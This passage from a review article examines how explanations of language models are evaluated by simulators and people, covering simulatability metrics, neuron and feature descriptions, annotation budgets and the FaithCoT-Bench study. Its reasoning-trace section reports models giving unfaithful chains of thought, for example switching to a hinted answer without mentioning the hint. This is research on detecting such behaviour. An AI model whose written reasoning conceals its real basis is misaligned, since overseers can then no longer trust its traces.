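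Explanations averaged 89.0% precision on SHP and 79.8% on StrategyQA, although the models answered SHP questions less accurately. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations aren't necessarily more precise on easier tasks. But the simulator was GPT-4 for SHP and people for StrategyQA, which may explain some of the 9-point difference.

### Checking an output is not predicting it

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer outputs. Their task models summarised news articles and gave advice on medical questions from a Taiwanese health website. Because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points, such as "include the key event". Annotators then checked whether each point applied to a new article and whether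 it appeared in the model's summary of that article. Precision is the share of points that appeared in the summary, counting only articles to which every point applied.

Three students annotated each task, and GPT-4 Turbo did the same checks. For news summaries, the average kappa was 0.61 between a student and GPT-4 Turbo and 0.54 between two students. For medical advice, the averages were 0.65 and 0.74, respectively. The averages between students are not very stable, since only three of every 15 explanations went to all three students. For news summaries, the kappas for pairs of students ranged from 0.35 to 0.71.

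These figures are higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but the annotators were looking for a point in an output they could see, rather than predicting anything. The results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo can do this kind of reading about as well as a student, but they don't show whether it can predict a model's behaviour as a person would.

The agreement figures also leave out other steps GPT-4 Turbo performed. It split 96% of the summary explanations into points correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma", a suspected cause, as a symptom the patient had reported. Such mistakes would distort the precision score even if every later label were correct.

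The study also has no condition without explanations. In the human evaluation, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. But most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway, so high precision there doesn't show that they learned anything from the explanation.

### People and models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, did include a condition without explanations, for both people and models. Their human study used 50 StrategyQA questions, with GPT-4's answers and explanations. Each question had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of them freely. The other four each made a particular kind of change to the original question:

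- changing an assumption behind it;
- replacing a key term with a related one;
- making a word like "most" stronger or weaker;
- adding background facts.

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-ups, first without its explanations and then with them. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. With about 700 predictions in each round, the 2-point gain has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the explanations may not have helped at all. The round with explanations always came second, so practice could also have contributed to the gain. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

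Two language models, which Hong and Roth call judges, appeared to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. The judges declined much more often without an explanation, which made their accuracy in that condition look low.

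The results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with follow-ups that GPT-4 also wrote, show how much this matters. The last row is a hypothetical calculation that replaces every declined guess with a coin toss.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without → with explanation | GPT-4.1, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the judge guessed | 56.6% → 91.4% | 76.8% → 91.9% |
| Correct, out of its guesses | 84.3% → 88.2% | 86.0% → 88.1% |
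| Correct, with declined guesses counted as wrong | 47.6% → 80.7% | 66.0% → 80.9% |
| Correct, with coin tosses for declined guesses | 69.3% → 85.0% | 77.6% → 85.0% |

The coin tosses cut both judges' gains roughly in half, to 16 and 7 points. If the judges could do better than chance on the questions they declined, the gains would shrink further. (In a few other rows of the published tables, a judge is correct on more questions than it guessed on, which is impossible, so the overall averages are only approximate.)

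People and the judges often made different predictions. Hong and Roth report that the predictions matched on 60.1% of the follow-ups without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures equal the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the paper's detailed results. Averaging the GPT-4.1 results the same way gives 56.6% in both conditions. If chance agreement is 50%, as it would be for two raters who each answered "yes" at random half the time, the kappas would be about 0.2 or lower.

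Chen and colleagues found much better agreement on the same dataset, but their annotators had passed an exam, followed a strict rule about what counts as an inference, and could mark a question as impossible to infer. Chen and colleagues also told the language models that wrote the follow-up questions to write ones that the explanation would help to answer. Agreement between people and a simulator therefore depends heavily on the instructions and the questions, so an agreement figure from one set-up can't validate the simulator in another.

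Low agreement with people doesn't mean that the judges were bad at predicting GPT-4. A judge that always predicted GPT-4 correctly would match people only 61% to 63% of the time, because that is how often people were right. To stand in for people, a simulator has to make the same mistakes they do. A more capable model may be worse at that, which is one possible reason GPT-4.1 matched people less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

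The volunteers also explained their guesses, which gives some idea of how people use explanations. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up. When the two questions were similar, many assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One volunteer noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

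### Normalized simulatability gain

GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-3.5 Turbo partly because it was already better at predicting GPT-4 without explanations. Mayne and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse. For example, with Gemma 3 4B as the task model, explanations raised accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%, a gain of 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so the NSG is 36.5%.

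Mayne and colleagues tested 18 task models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six of the datasets consist of records about people, such as patients or employees, and the task is to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The second question in each pair describes another real record that differs from the first in at most two features. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Averaged over five simulators, every task model's explanations improved the predictions, with an NSG ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

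All five simulators were language models, and the study reports no predictions by people. Its results show that explanations help language models predict other language models. It is unknown how much explanations would help a person, and the differences between the five simulators suggest that the effect could be quite different. The NSG for each simulator in this table is calculated from its gain and its accuracy without explanations.

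| Simulator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

Normalizing reduces the differences between simulators but doesn't remove them. The two strongest simulators gained less than the others, even relative to the room they had to improve.

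Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When the task model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% of the time with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. Mayne and colleagues count this correction as a real benefit of explanations. But people may need it less, since many of Hong and Roth's volunteers assumed the answer would stay the same.

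The five simulators broadly agreed on which task models had the most helpful explanations. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.75. This makes it less likely that the ranking is peculiar to one simulator, but all five could still differ from people in the same way.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanations conveyed anything specific to the task model. They replaced each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, this lowered the NSG from 35.9% to 31.7%. The NSG also fell for each of the other four families, but by less, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack. Most of the benefit remained after the swap, however. Perhaps different models weigh the same features in similar ways, or perhaps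 any sensible explanation makes a simulator's predictions more stable.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

A simulator can also do well without learning anything from an explanation, by solving the original task and assuming that the task model gave the same answer. Poché and colleagues investigated this by replicating ConSim, an automatic test of explanations that Poché introduced with a different group in 2025.

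In ConSim, the task model sorts texts into classes, such as short biographies into professions. The simulator reads a description of the task and 20 texts with the task model's predictions, then predicts the task model's output for 20 new texts. Explanations may accompany the first 20 texts or describe the task model as a whole, but they never accompany the new texts, so they can't directly reveal an answer as they can in LAS. The task model misclassified half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score about 0.5.

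The original study covered only concept-based explanations, which describe patterns inside the task model with lists of words. The replication produced a broadly similar ranking of the methods for finding these patterns. Poché and colleagues then added explanations that show which words in a text mattered most, and explanations in ordinary prose.

On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the task model's predictions. To score 0.7, a simulator must correctly predict at least 40% of the task model's errors. It can do this without information about the task model, presumably because texts that mislead one model often mislead another, or because some of the "correct" labels are debatable.

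The problem is clearest on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Given only the task description, every simulator chose the correct class more than 90% of the time. But with or without explanations, the simulators matched the task model on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, because they were classifying the reviews themselves instead of predicting the model's answers.

Explanations usually made little difference to the simulators' predictions. On average, a simulator gave the same prediction with any two versions of the prompt 77% to 90% of the time. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations typically raised the score by one to three points. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations.

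The quality of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the scores either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence *against* the class "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when its own answer differed, generally lowered the scores.

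Poché and colleagues propose the shortcut hypothesis, that a simulator's predictions depend mainly on its own knowledge of the task and that explanations change them only slightly. Alternatively, these explanations may have contained little useful information. This objection applies especially to the prose explanations, because a separate language model wrote them, not the classifier whose behaviour they were supposed to explain.

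Still, the researchers found similar results for three simulators and three kinds of explanation, which makes a problem with the test itself more likely. Explanations also helped most on GoEmotions, where the simulator had to distinguish between similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. That fits the hypothesis, since an explanation can help more when the simulator can't easily solve the task without it.

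Which type of explanation helps simulators most may also depend on the test. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared descriptions of which words mattered with explanations that question-answering models wrote for their own answers. According to Poché and colleagues, the step-by-step explanations in that study helped simulators substantially more than the descriptions did. In Poché and colleagues' own experiments, prose explanations didn't reliably help.

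### Hiding the class names

A second version of ConSim is meant to prevent the shortcut. It replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the simulator can't match a text to a class using only prior knowledge of what a surgeon does. It has to infer what each label means from the examples and explanations.

This allows a different kind of leak. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation that describes each class by its own name. If Class_0 stands for "surgeon", its explanation is "surgeon". It gives no information about how the task model makes its decisions, but it lets the simulator translate the labels back and solve the task as before.

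With the class names visible, these explanations changed the average score by only 0.002. With the names hidden, they scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. A method can therefore rank highly in this version of ConSim because its explanations identify the classes, even if they contain little information about the task model. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve this problem, because synonyms could also reveal the classes.

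Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of useless explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden. They also recommend:

- including many of the task model's errors in the sample;
- using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results for each;
- repeating the test with enough different samples, and reporting the size of effects as well as their statistical significance;
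- choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve by itself.

They tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and on tasks that were probably in the simulators' training data. They warn that the results may not hold for larger models. A stronger model might follow explanations more closely, but it would also be better at solving the task without them, so the problem could grow or shrink.

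### Why agreement with people can hide a shortcut

The replication didn't include human simulators, but comparing the language model's final predictions with people's might not have revealed the shortcut anyway. Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews and gets 90 right. Without an explanation, a person predicts that the classifier will always give the correct label, and is right 90 times. The explanation shows that the classifier treats any review containing the word "funny" as positive, which lets the person predict 6 of the 10 errors and be right 96 times.

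A simulator that ignores the explanation and classifies the reviews correctly will score 90 with or without it. With the explanation, it agrees with the person on 94 of the 100 reviews, for a kappa of about 0.88. That is higher than any kappa between a person and a language model in the studies above. Yet the explanation raised the person's score by 6 points and did not change the simulator's, and the metric is supposed to measure that gain.

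Including more errors makes the difference easier to see. If the classifier had got 50 of the 100 reviews wrong and the person still predicted 60% of those errors, the person and the simulator would agree on only 70 reviews, and kappa would fall to about 0.4. Even then, low agreement alone wouldn't show that the simulator had ignored the explanation.

People can also answer the question themselves instead of using the explanation. Hong and Roth told their volunteers, under the heading "Very important", to guess the robot's answer and not give their own opinion. If people and a simulator both answered the question themselves, they could agree almost perfectly without using the explanation.

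A better check is to have people and the simulator make predictions with and without each explanation, then compare how their success changes. Hase and colleagues attempted this with example-level LAS, but T5 matched people much less closely on that measure than on leakage. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Limpijankit and colleagues included a condition without explanations, and Mayne and colleagues had no human simulators. Hong and Roth collected predictions from people and models in both conditions, but they report agreement only within each condition, not whether the same explanations helped both people and models.

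## Do automatic scores match people for explanations of neurons and reasoning traces?

Simulators can also test explanations of what happens inside a model. A neuron is a unit of a neural network. For each token (a word or part of a word) the network reads, each neuron has an activation, a number that is high when the neuron responds strongly. If a description of a neuron, such as "years, specifically four-digit years", is right, a reader should be able to use it to predict where in a text the neuron will respond.

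### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this into an automatic score. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
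2. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It reads the description and some passages without the real activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. A program computes the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the description's score.

Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (less than 1%) had a description scoring 0.8 or more. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report an average score of 0.147 for one of the network's layers.

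The correlation is itself a proxy for a test that takes more compute. In that test, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's output changed. They found that the two measures agreed reasonably well and mostly used the correlation.

They also hired contractors to write and evaluate descriptions. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 was still a worse simulator than a person. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the team also wanted to rule out the possibility that high-scoring descriptions worked only because they contained information that GPT-4 could use and people couldn't. This would be an extreme form of the pragmatic drift that Hase and colleagues worried about. The contractors preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which is some reassurance. But a preference is a rating, and Chen and colleagues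 found that ratings of a model's explanations were almost unrelated to how well people could use those explanations to predict the model's behavior.

### Descriptions that are too broad

The score detects some faults better than others. EleutherAI, a research organisation that develops open-source tools for this work, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad but can still score highly.

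A description's score depends on the passages used to test it. Suppose a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description mentions only "stop". If 100,000 tokens of ordinary text contain "stop" 30 times, and only 5 of these follow "don't" or "won't", a simulator that marks all 30 would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the unit's real responses (treating both as yes or no). But researchers usually take many of the scoring passages from those that activate the unit most. In those passages, nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", so the same description scores close to 1.

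*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. The researchers also collected sentences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the activating words fitted the description.

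On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the words that fit its description (precision), and the description covered only 50% of the words that the neuron responded to (recall). For example, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. GPT-4's descriptions did contain real information, since their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.56, compared with zero for randomly chosen descriptions. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, but all 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are usually weak over such a narrow range.

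With 64% precision and 50% recall, the descriptions missed about 1.8 activations for every one they wrongly predicted. This ratio depends on how many sentences of each kind Huang and colleagues included. It also compares the descriptions with the neurons' activations, not with human judgments. People checked the test sentences, but nobody predicted activations by hand, so the study doesn't show how often a human simulator and GPT-4 would disagree.

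It does explain why the original score overlooks false predictions. GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the mistake will almost never lower the score. T5 also missed leaks in the expert sample, but probably because it was a weak model. Even a perfect model would miss the mistake in this description if none of the ten passages revealed it.

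Even an accurate description of a neuron may not explain what the network does. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the role their descriptions suggested.

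### Spotting the intruder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a short description can't cover them. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron, but there can be millions of features, too many for people to describe or check by hand, and predicting a feature's activation for every token is slow.

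Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed several scores that take less compute than the original simulation score. In "detection", a language model reads a description and decides which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", the model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. In EleutherAI's earlier tests, the average of these two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. That correlation compares automatic scores with each other, so it doesn't show whether they match people's judgments.

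In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared automatic scores with human ones, using a test that needs no written descriptions. An evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the same feature and have the activating tokens highlighted. The fifth is an intruder that doesn't activate the feature and has random tokens highlighted. If the evaluator can pick out the intruder, the feature has a recognisable meaning, even if nobody can put it into words. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

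As in the LAS study, the authors served as the human annotators. They answered questions about 105 features from a small language model, usually 10 to 20 per feature, and were right 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions per feature. The Spearman correlation between the human and model accuracies was 0.83, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.88.

That is much higher than the 0.53 and 0.29 in the LAS study, but the comparison favours the newer result because each of its human scores averages many answers, which removes much of the noise, while every LAS label depended on one or two guesses. Even so, if a person is right 64% of the time on a feature, their score over 15 questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a perfect correlation was not achievable.

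Unlike Hase and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose also measured agreement between people. On 40 features, the two human evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one evaluator's and 0.69 with the other's. The scores are rough because they came from only three to five questions per feature. The 95% interval for the 0.69 correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.82. Claude seems to substitute for one evaluator nearly as well as the other evaluator does, but a larger sample could change that.

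When people and the model differed, people usually did better, so the model underestimated how interpretable the features were. The paper describes this as good news because it suggests that the model isn't relying on patterns that people can't see. T5 erred in the same direction on leakage in the expert sample, missing leaks more often than it reported false ones.

Memory may account for part of the gap. Claude saw each question in isolation, while the human evaluators saw several questions about the same feature and could gradually learn what it responded to. The researchers shuffled the features to limit this, but someone who had already seen ten examples of a feature would still have an advantage.

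They also compared the human results with other automatic scores on the 105 features:

| Automatic score | Uses a written description | Pearson correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, done by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to turn passages into lists of numbers, and measures whether passages that activate a feature are more similar to each other than to other passages. The small model needed extra training for this task, and without it the correlation was only 0.42. The top three correlations are too close to rank with this many features. Detection is clearly worse, perhaps because it ignores the token highlighting that the human evaluators could see.

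Agreement with people also depends on the language model. On 56 of the features, scores from four stronger models had correlations of 0.76 to about 0.83 with the human scores, while those from Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.52. Llama 3.1 8B could barely do the task, finding the intruder only 27% of the time.

These results support using a strong language model to judge whether a *feature* is interpretable. They are weaker evidence that it can judge a *description*, because the human evaluators never read the descriptions. Fuzzing scores may be high for features that people find clear even if the descriptions are too broad.

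### What people can see in a reasoning trace

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected human labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* to test whether automatic methods can detect such unfaithful traces.

Four models answered 378 questions on logic, mathematics, common misconceptions and biology. Two experts in language-model reasoning then labelled more than 1,000 traces in three rounds. They first worked independently, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, then checked each other's labels. They discarded traces on which they still disagreed. Their final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. Kappa was calculated after discussion, so it doesn't measure how often two experts working alone would agree.

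The experts couldn't observe the model's internal reasoning either, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, and Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that people can't verify faithfulness by inspecting an explanation. The experts instead looked for two kinds of visible signs. Some suggest that the model chose the answer first and justified it afterwards, for example by discussing only the evidence in its favour. Others are breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps or unexplained reversals.

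Such signs can be misleading. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, the model wrote that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, and concluded that it never stood for anything. That is correct and seems to follow, but the annotators marked the trace as unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning. A person can also take a step in their head without writing it down. The labels are therefore closer to a judgement of whether the reasoning is coherent than to a measurement of what the model did.

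Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods, including two simple baselines. A language model that judged the whole trace usually did best, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.59 against the human labels on the logic questions. T5's kappa for leakage, 0.50, falls within that range. The published judge prompt describes the same two groups of signs as the annotation guidelines, which probably helped. A judge that only looked for mistaken steps did worse, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.34.

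The best judge's F1 score on the questions about misconceptions was 76.1 for traces from Qwen2.5-7B but only 52.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 50.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that F1 falls when fewer traces are unfaithful, even if the judge is just as good at telling them from faithful ones. For example, a judge that catches 80% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 76 if 40% of the traces are unfaithful, but 55 if only 15% are. The two stronger models did produce fewer unfaithful traces overall.

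In the 15% case, for every 100 traces, the judge would raise 17 false alarms and miss 3 unfaithful traces. The study doesn't report these two kinds of error separately. A reader could in principle calculate them from the accuracy, kappa and F1 in its tables, but some of those figures are inconsistent. For GPT-4o-mini's traces on the mathematics questions, the best judge has a reported accuracy of 63% and a kappa of 0.46, but the highest kappa possible with that accuracy is 0.35.

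### Right and wrong answers

A trace can be faithful even if its answer is wrong, because a model may honestly set out a bad argument. In practice, though, the annotators found unfaithful reasoning much more often when the answer was wrong. The labels have changed since the paper appeared, so this table gives both the original counts and those in the dataset's public release of May 2026:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
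|---|---|---|---|
| Original, right answers | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Original, wrong answers | 189 | 204 | 52% |
| 2026 release, right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| 2026 release, wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

In the 2026 release, 69% of the unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the original counts.

Other researchers have since audited the release, testing automatic methods separately on right and wrong answers. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

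| Method | AUROC on right answers | AUROC on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Following the answer's probability through the trace | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Checking whether the text supports each step | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Removing steps to see whether the answer changes | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Only the judge did better than chance on wrong answers. The intervals for the other methods reach about 0.6, so those methods might have a small effect that the sample couldn't detect. Some of the results on right answers are weaker than they look, because the auditors reversed the direction of the second method after seeing that this fitted the labels better, and the third method mostly reflected trace length.

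Step removal did worse than chance on right answers, so it tended to rank the traces backwards. The idea behind it is that if the answer stays the same when steps are deleted, the model didn't need those steps. But a model that can solve a problem can often fill in the missing steps, in which case the method flags its honest reasoning as suspect.

The auditors found the same reversal in an experiment without human labels. They took questions that two models had got wrong, gave the models a hint about the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Step removal again ranked these traces as *less* suspicious than ordinary correct ones (AUROC 0.39 and 0.25). This supports the explanation, although the ordinary traces all came from questions the models could already solve, which made the reversal more likely.

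Predicting unfaithful reasoning only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70, better than every method except the judge. A method can therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it mainly detects wrong answers. If the annotators knew which answers were wrong, that may have influenced their judgments too.

The audit's AUROC scores don't show whether missed cases or false alarms are more common, because AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. These errors can be counted for the simple rule that every wrong answer is unfaithful. On the 2026 labels, the rule raises 281 false alarms and misses 107 unfaithful traces. On the original labels, the two errors are almost equal, at 189 and 185. The balance of errors also depended on the data for leakage. T5 mostly missed leaks in the expert sample, but would probably raise more false alarms in the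 full datasets.

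## What does expert annotation cost, and how much data can it cover?

Hase and colleagues cite the annotation workload as the reason for relying on proxies. Even 1,800 expert responses, three for each of 600 data points, covered less than 1% of the data.

### The LAS annotation budget

The paper doesn't give the total behind that percentage, but we can reconstruct it from the tables. The main results cover 950 CommonsenseQA questions and 9,824 SNLI sentence pairs, 10,774 items in all. Each item has explanations from nine sources: people, the four task models, and four versions of the multi-task models that the team retrained with feedback from a simulator. That makes about 97,000 points, and 600 is 0.6% of that total. With only the five sources in the main comparison, the share would be 1.1%, so the larger total fits the paper's wording better.

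Labelling all 97,000 points by hand would take about 291,000 responses. The paper doesn't report how long a response took. If each took 30 seconds, the three authors would have spent 15 hours between them. The full job would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Each new explanation method would add 32,000 responses.

An annotator who sees only the question makes a guess that doesn't depend on any explanation, so one guess could be reused for all nine sources. This would reduce the total to about 205,000, provided that annotators would guess the same answer whichever model they were simulating.

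The experts' coverage, less than 1% overall, was also very uneven across sources. They did simulations for only two of the nine sources, covering 16% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 1.5% of the SNLI pairs.

### What precision does a budget buy?

A small share of the data isn't a problem in itself. The precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, unless the sample is a large part of it. To estimate a correlation ρ to within ±w with 95% confidence, the number of items needed is roughly:

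n ≈ 3 + [1.96 × (1 − ρ²) / w]²

This follows from Fisher's interval. For the example-level LAS correlation of 0.29, it gives:

| Margin of error | Items | Responses (three per item) |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 | 150 | 450 |
| ±0.10 | 330 | 980 |
| ±0.07 (the expert study) | 600 | 1,800 |
| ±0.05 | 1,300 | 3,900 |
| ±0.02 | 8,100 | 24,000 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many responses. Splitting the data also increases the number of responses needed. Each of the four combinations of dataset and source had 150 points, so a separate correlation for each would have a margin of about ±0.15. Reducing all four margins to ±0.05 would take about 15,500 responses.

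The smaller the difference between two explanation methods, the more judgments it takes to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a rule for studies in which people choose between two models' outputs. If one model wins a share of 0.5 + δ of the comparisons, detecting the difference takes about 2.63/δ² judgments. (The constant matches a test at the usual 5% significance level with a 90% chance of detecting the difference.) For a model that wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06, so it takes about 731 judgments. Typical sample sizes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, are 500 judgments or fewer, according to the paper. If a study of that size finds no difference, it probably collected too few judgments to detect one, so its result isn't evidence that the models are equally good.

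The same standard can be applied to LAS by assuming that half of each expert sample is non-leaking, so that the sample's average gain estimates LAS directly, and that gains vary as much as they did in the expert study. Detecting the 2.4-point difference between ST-RA and human explanations on SNLI would then take about 9,600 items per source, or 58,000 responses. About 4,800 of the human explanations would have to be non-leaking, but the test set has only about 300 of these. Even when T5 labelled every item in the test set, the margins of error were too wide to separate the two sources.

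Larger differences need far fewer annotations to check. On SNLI, ST-RA scored 22.6 points higher than the multi-task reasoning model, whose explanations seemed to mislead T5. If people were affected to the same degree, about 110 items per source, or 650 responses in total, would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the 9.8-point gap from the third random seed would take about 580 items per source. The gap may well be smaller for people than for T5, but a study the size of the original could have tested one of the paper's main findings.

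### More items or more annotators?

A fixed number of labels can cover many items once or fewer items several times. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that collecting one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers, if the budget is large enough.

If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the measured gap between the classifiers 1.32 times as large as with single labels. Spending the same budget on single labels for three times as many items is better, because it makes the gap stand out from the noise √3, or about 1.73, times as clearly. Dorner and Hardt found no exception for small budgets in a numerical search of more than four billion settings. The result can fail if annotators' errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if items are expensive to obtain before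 labelling.

Their theorem doesn't cover LAS directly, but the same reasoning applies to any average. Annotating a new item helps average out differences between items and between people, while a second opinion on an old item helps only with differences between people. Using one expert per role was therefore an efficient way to estimate average gains.

Rankings can also stay the same with very few annotations when the methods' scores differ widely. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) compared four kinds of heat map and a random baseline on photographs of food. The ranking was the same with an average of 0.3 workers per image as with 10, although some scores changed by 0.05.

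Collecting one label per item is a worse choice when disagreement between annotators matters. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between a model that answers as people do and one with added noise, basing the answers on real datasets. On a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, the design that detected the difference with the fewest responses used 2,500, one per comment, when models were scored by accuracy against the majority vote. When they were scored by a metric that compares the full spread of answers, it used 1,000, with 120 per comment.

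That second design covers only about eight comments. Eight were enough because the simulated weaker model was equally noisy on every item, but T5 may fail only on certain kinds of explanation, which eight items could easily miss. The best design also depends on the statistical goal. For the same metric and dataset, the confidence interval was narrowest with five responses per comment. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more than ten raters per item to capture the range of human opinion, but agree that extra items help more when the target is the majority vote.

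For LAS, ten readers in each role would show how ambiguous an explanation is, but 1,800 responses would then cover only 60 items. As a compromise, the same 1,800 responses could cover 500 items once and 100 of them a second time, with three new people. The margin for the correlation would widen only from ±0.07 to ±0.08, and the repeated items would give a rough estimate of how well experts agree, which the original study lacks.

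### Paying a crowd to check neuron descriptions

Checking descriptions of neurons gets expensive quickly, because each description makes a claim about every possible input. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers check descriptions of neurons in two image-recognition models. A worker saw a description and 15 images and selected the images that fit. The description's score was the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations. Earlier crowd studies had usually shown people only the images that activated a neuron most, which can't reveal whether a description is too broad.

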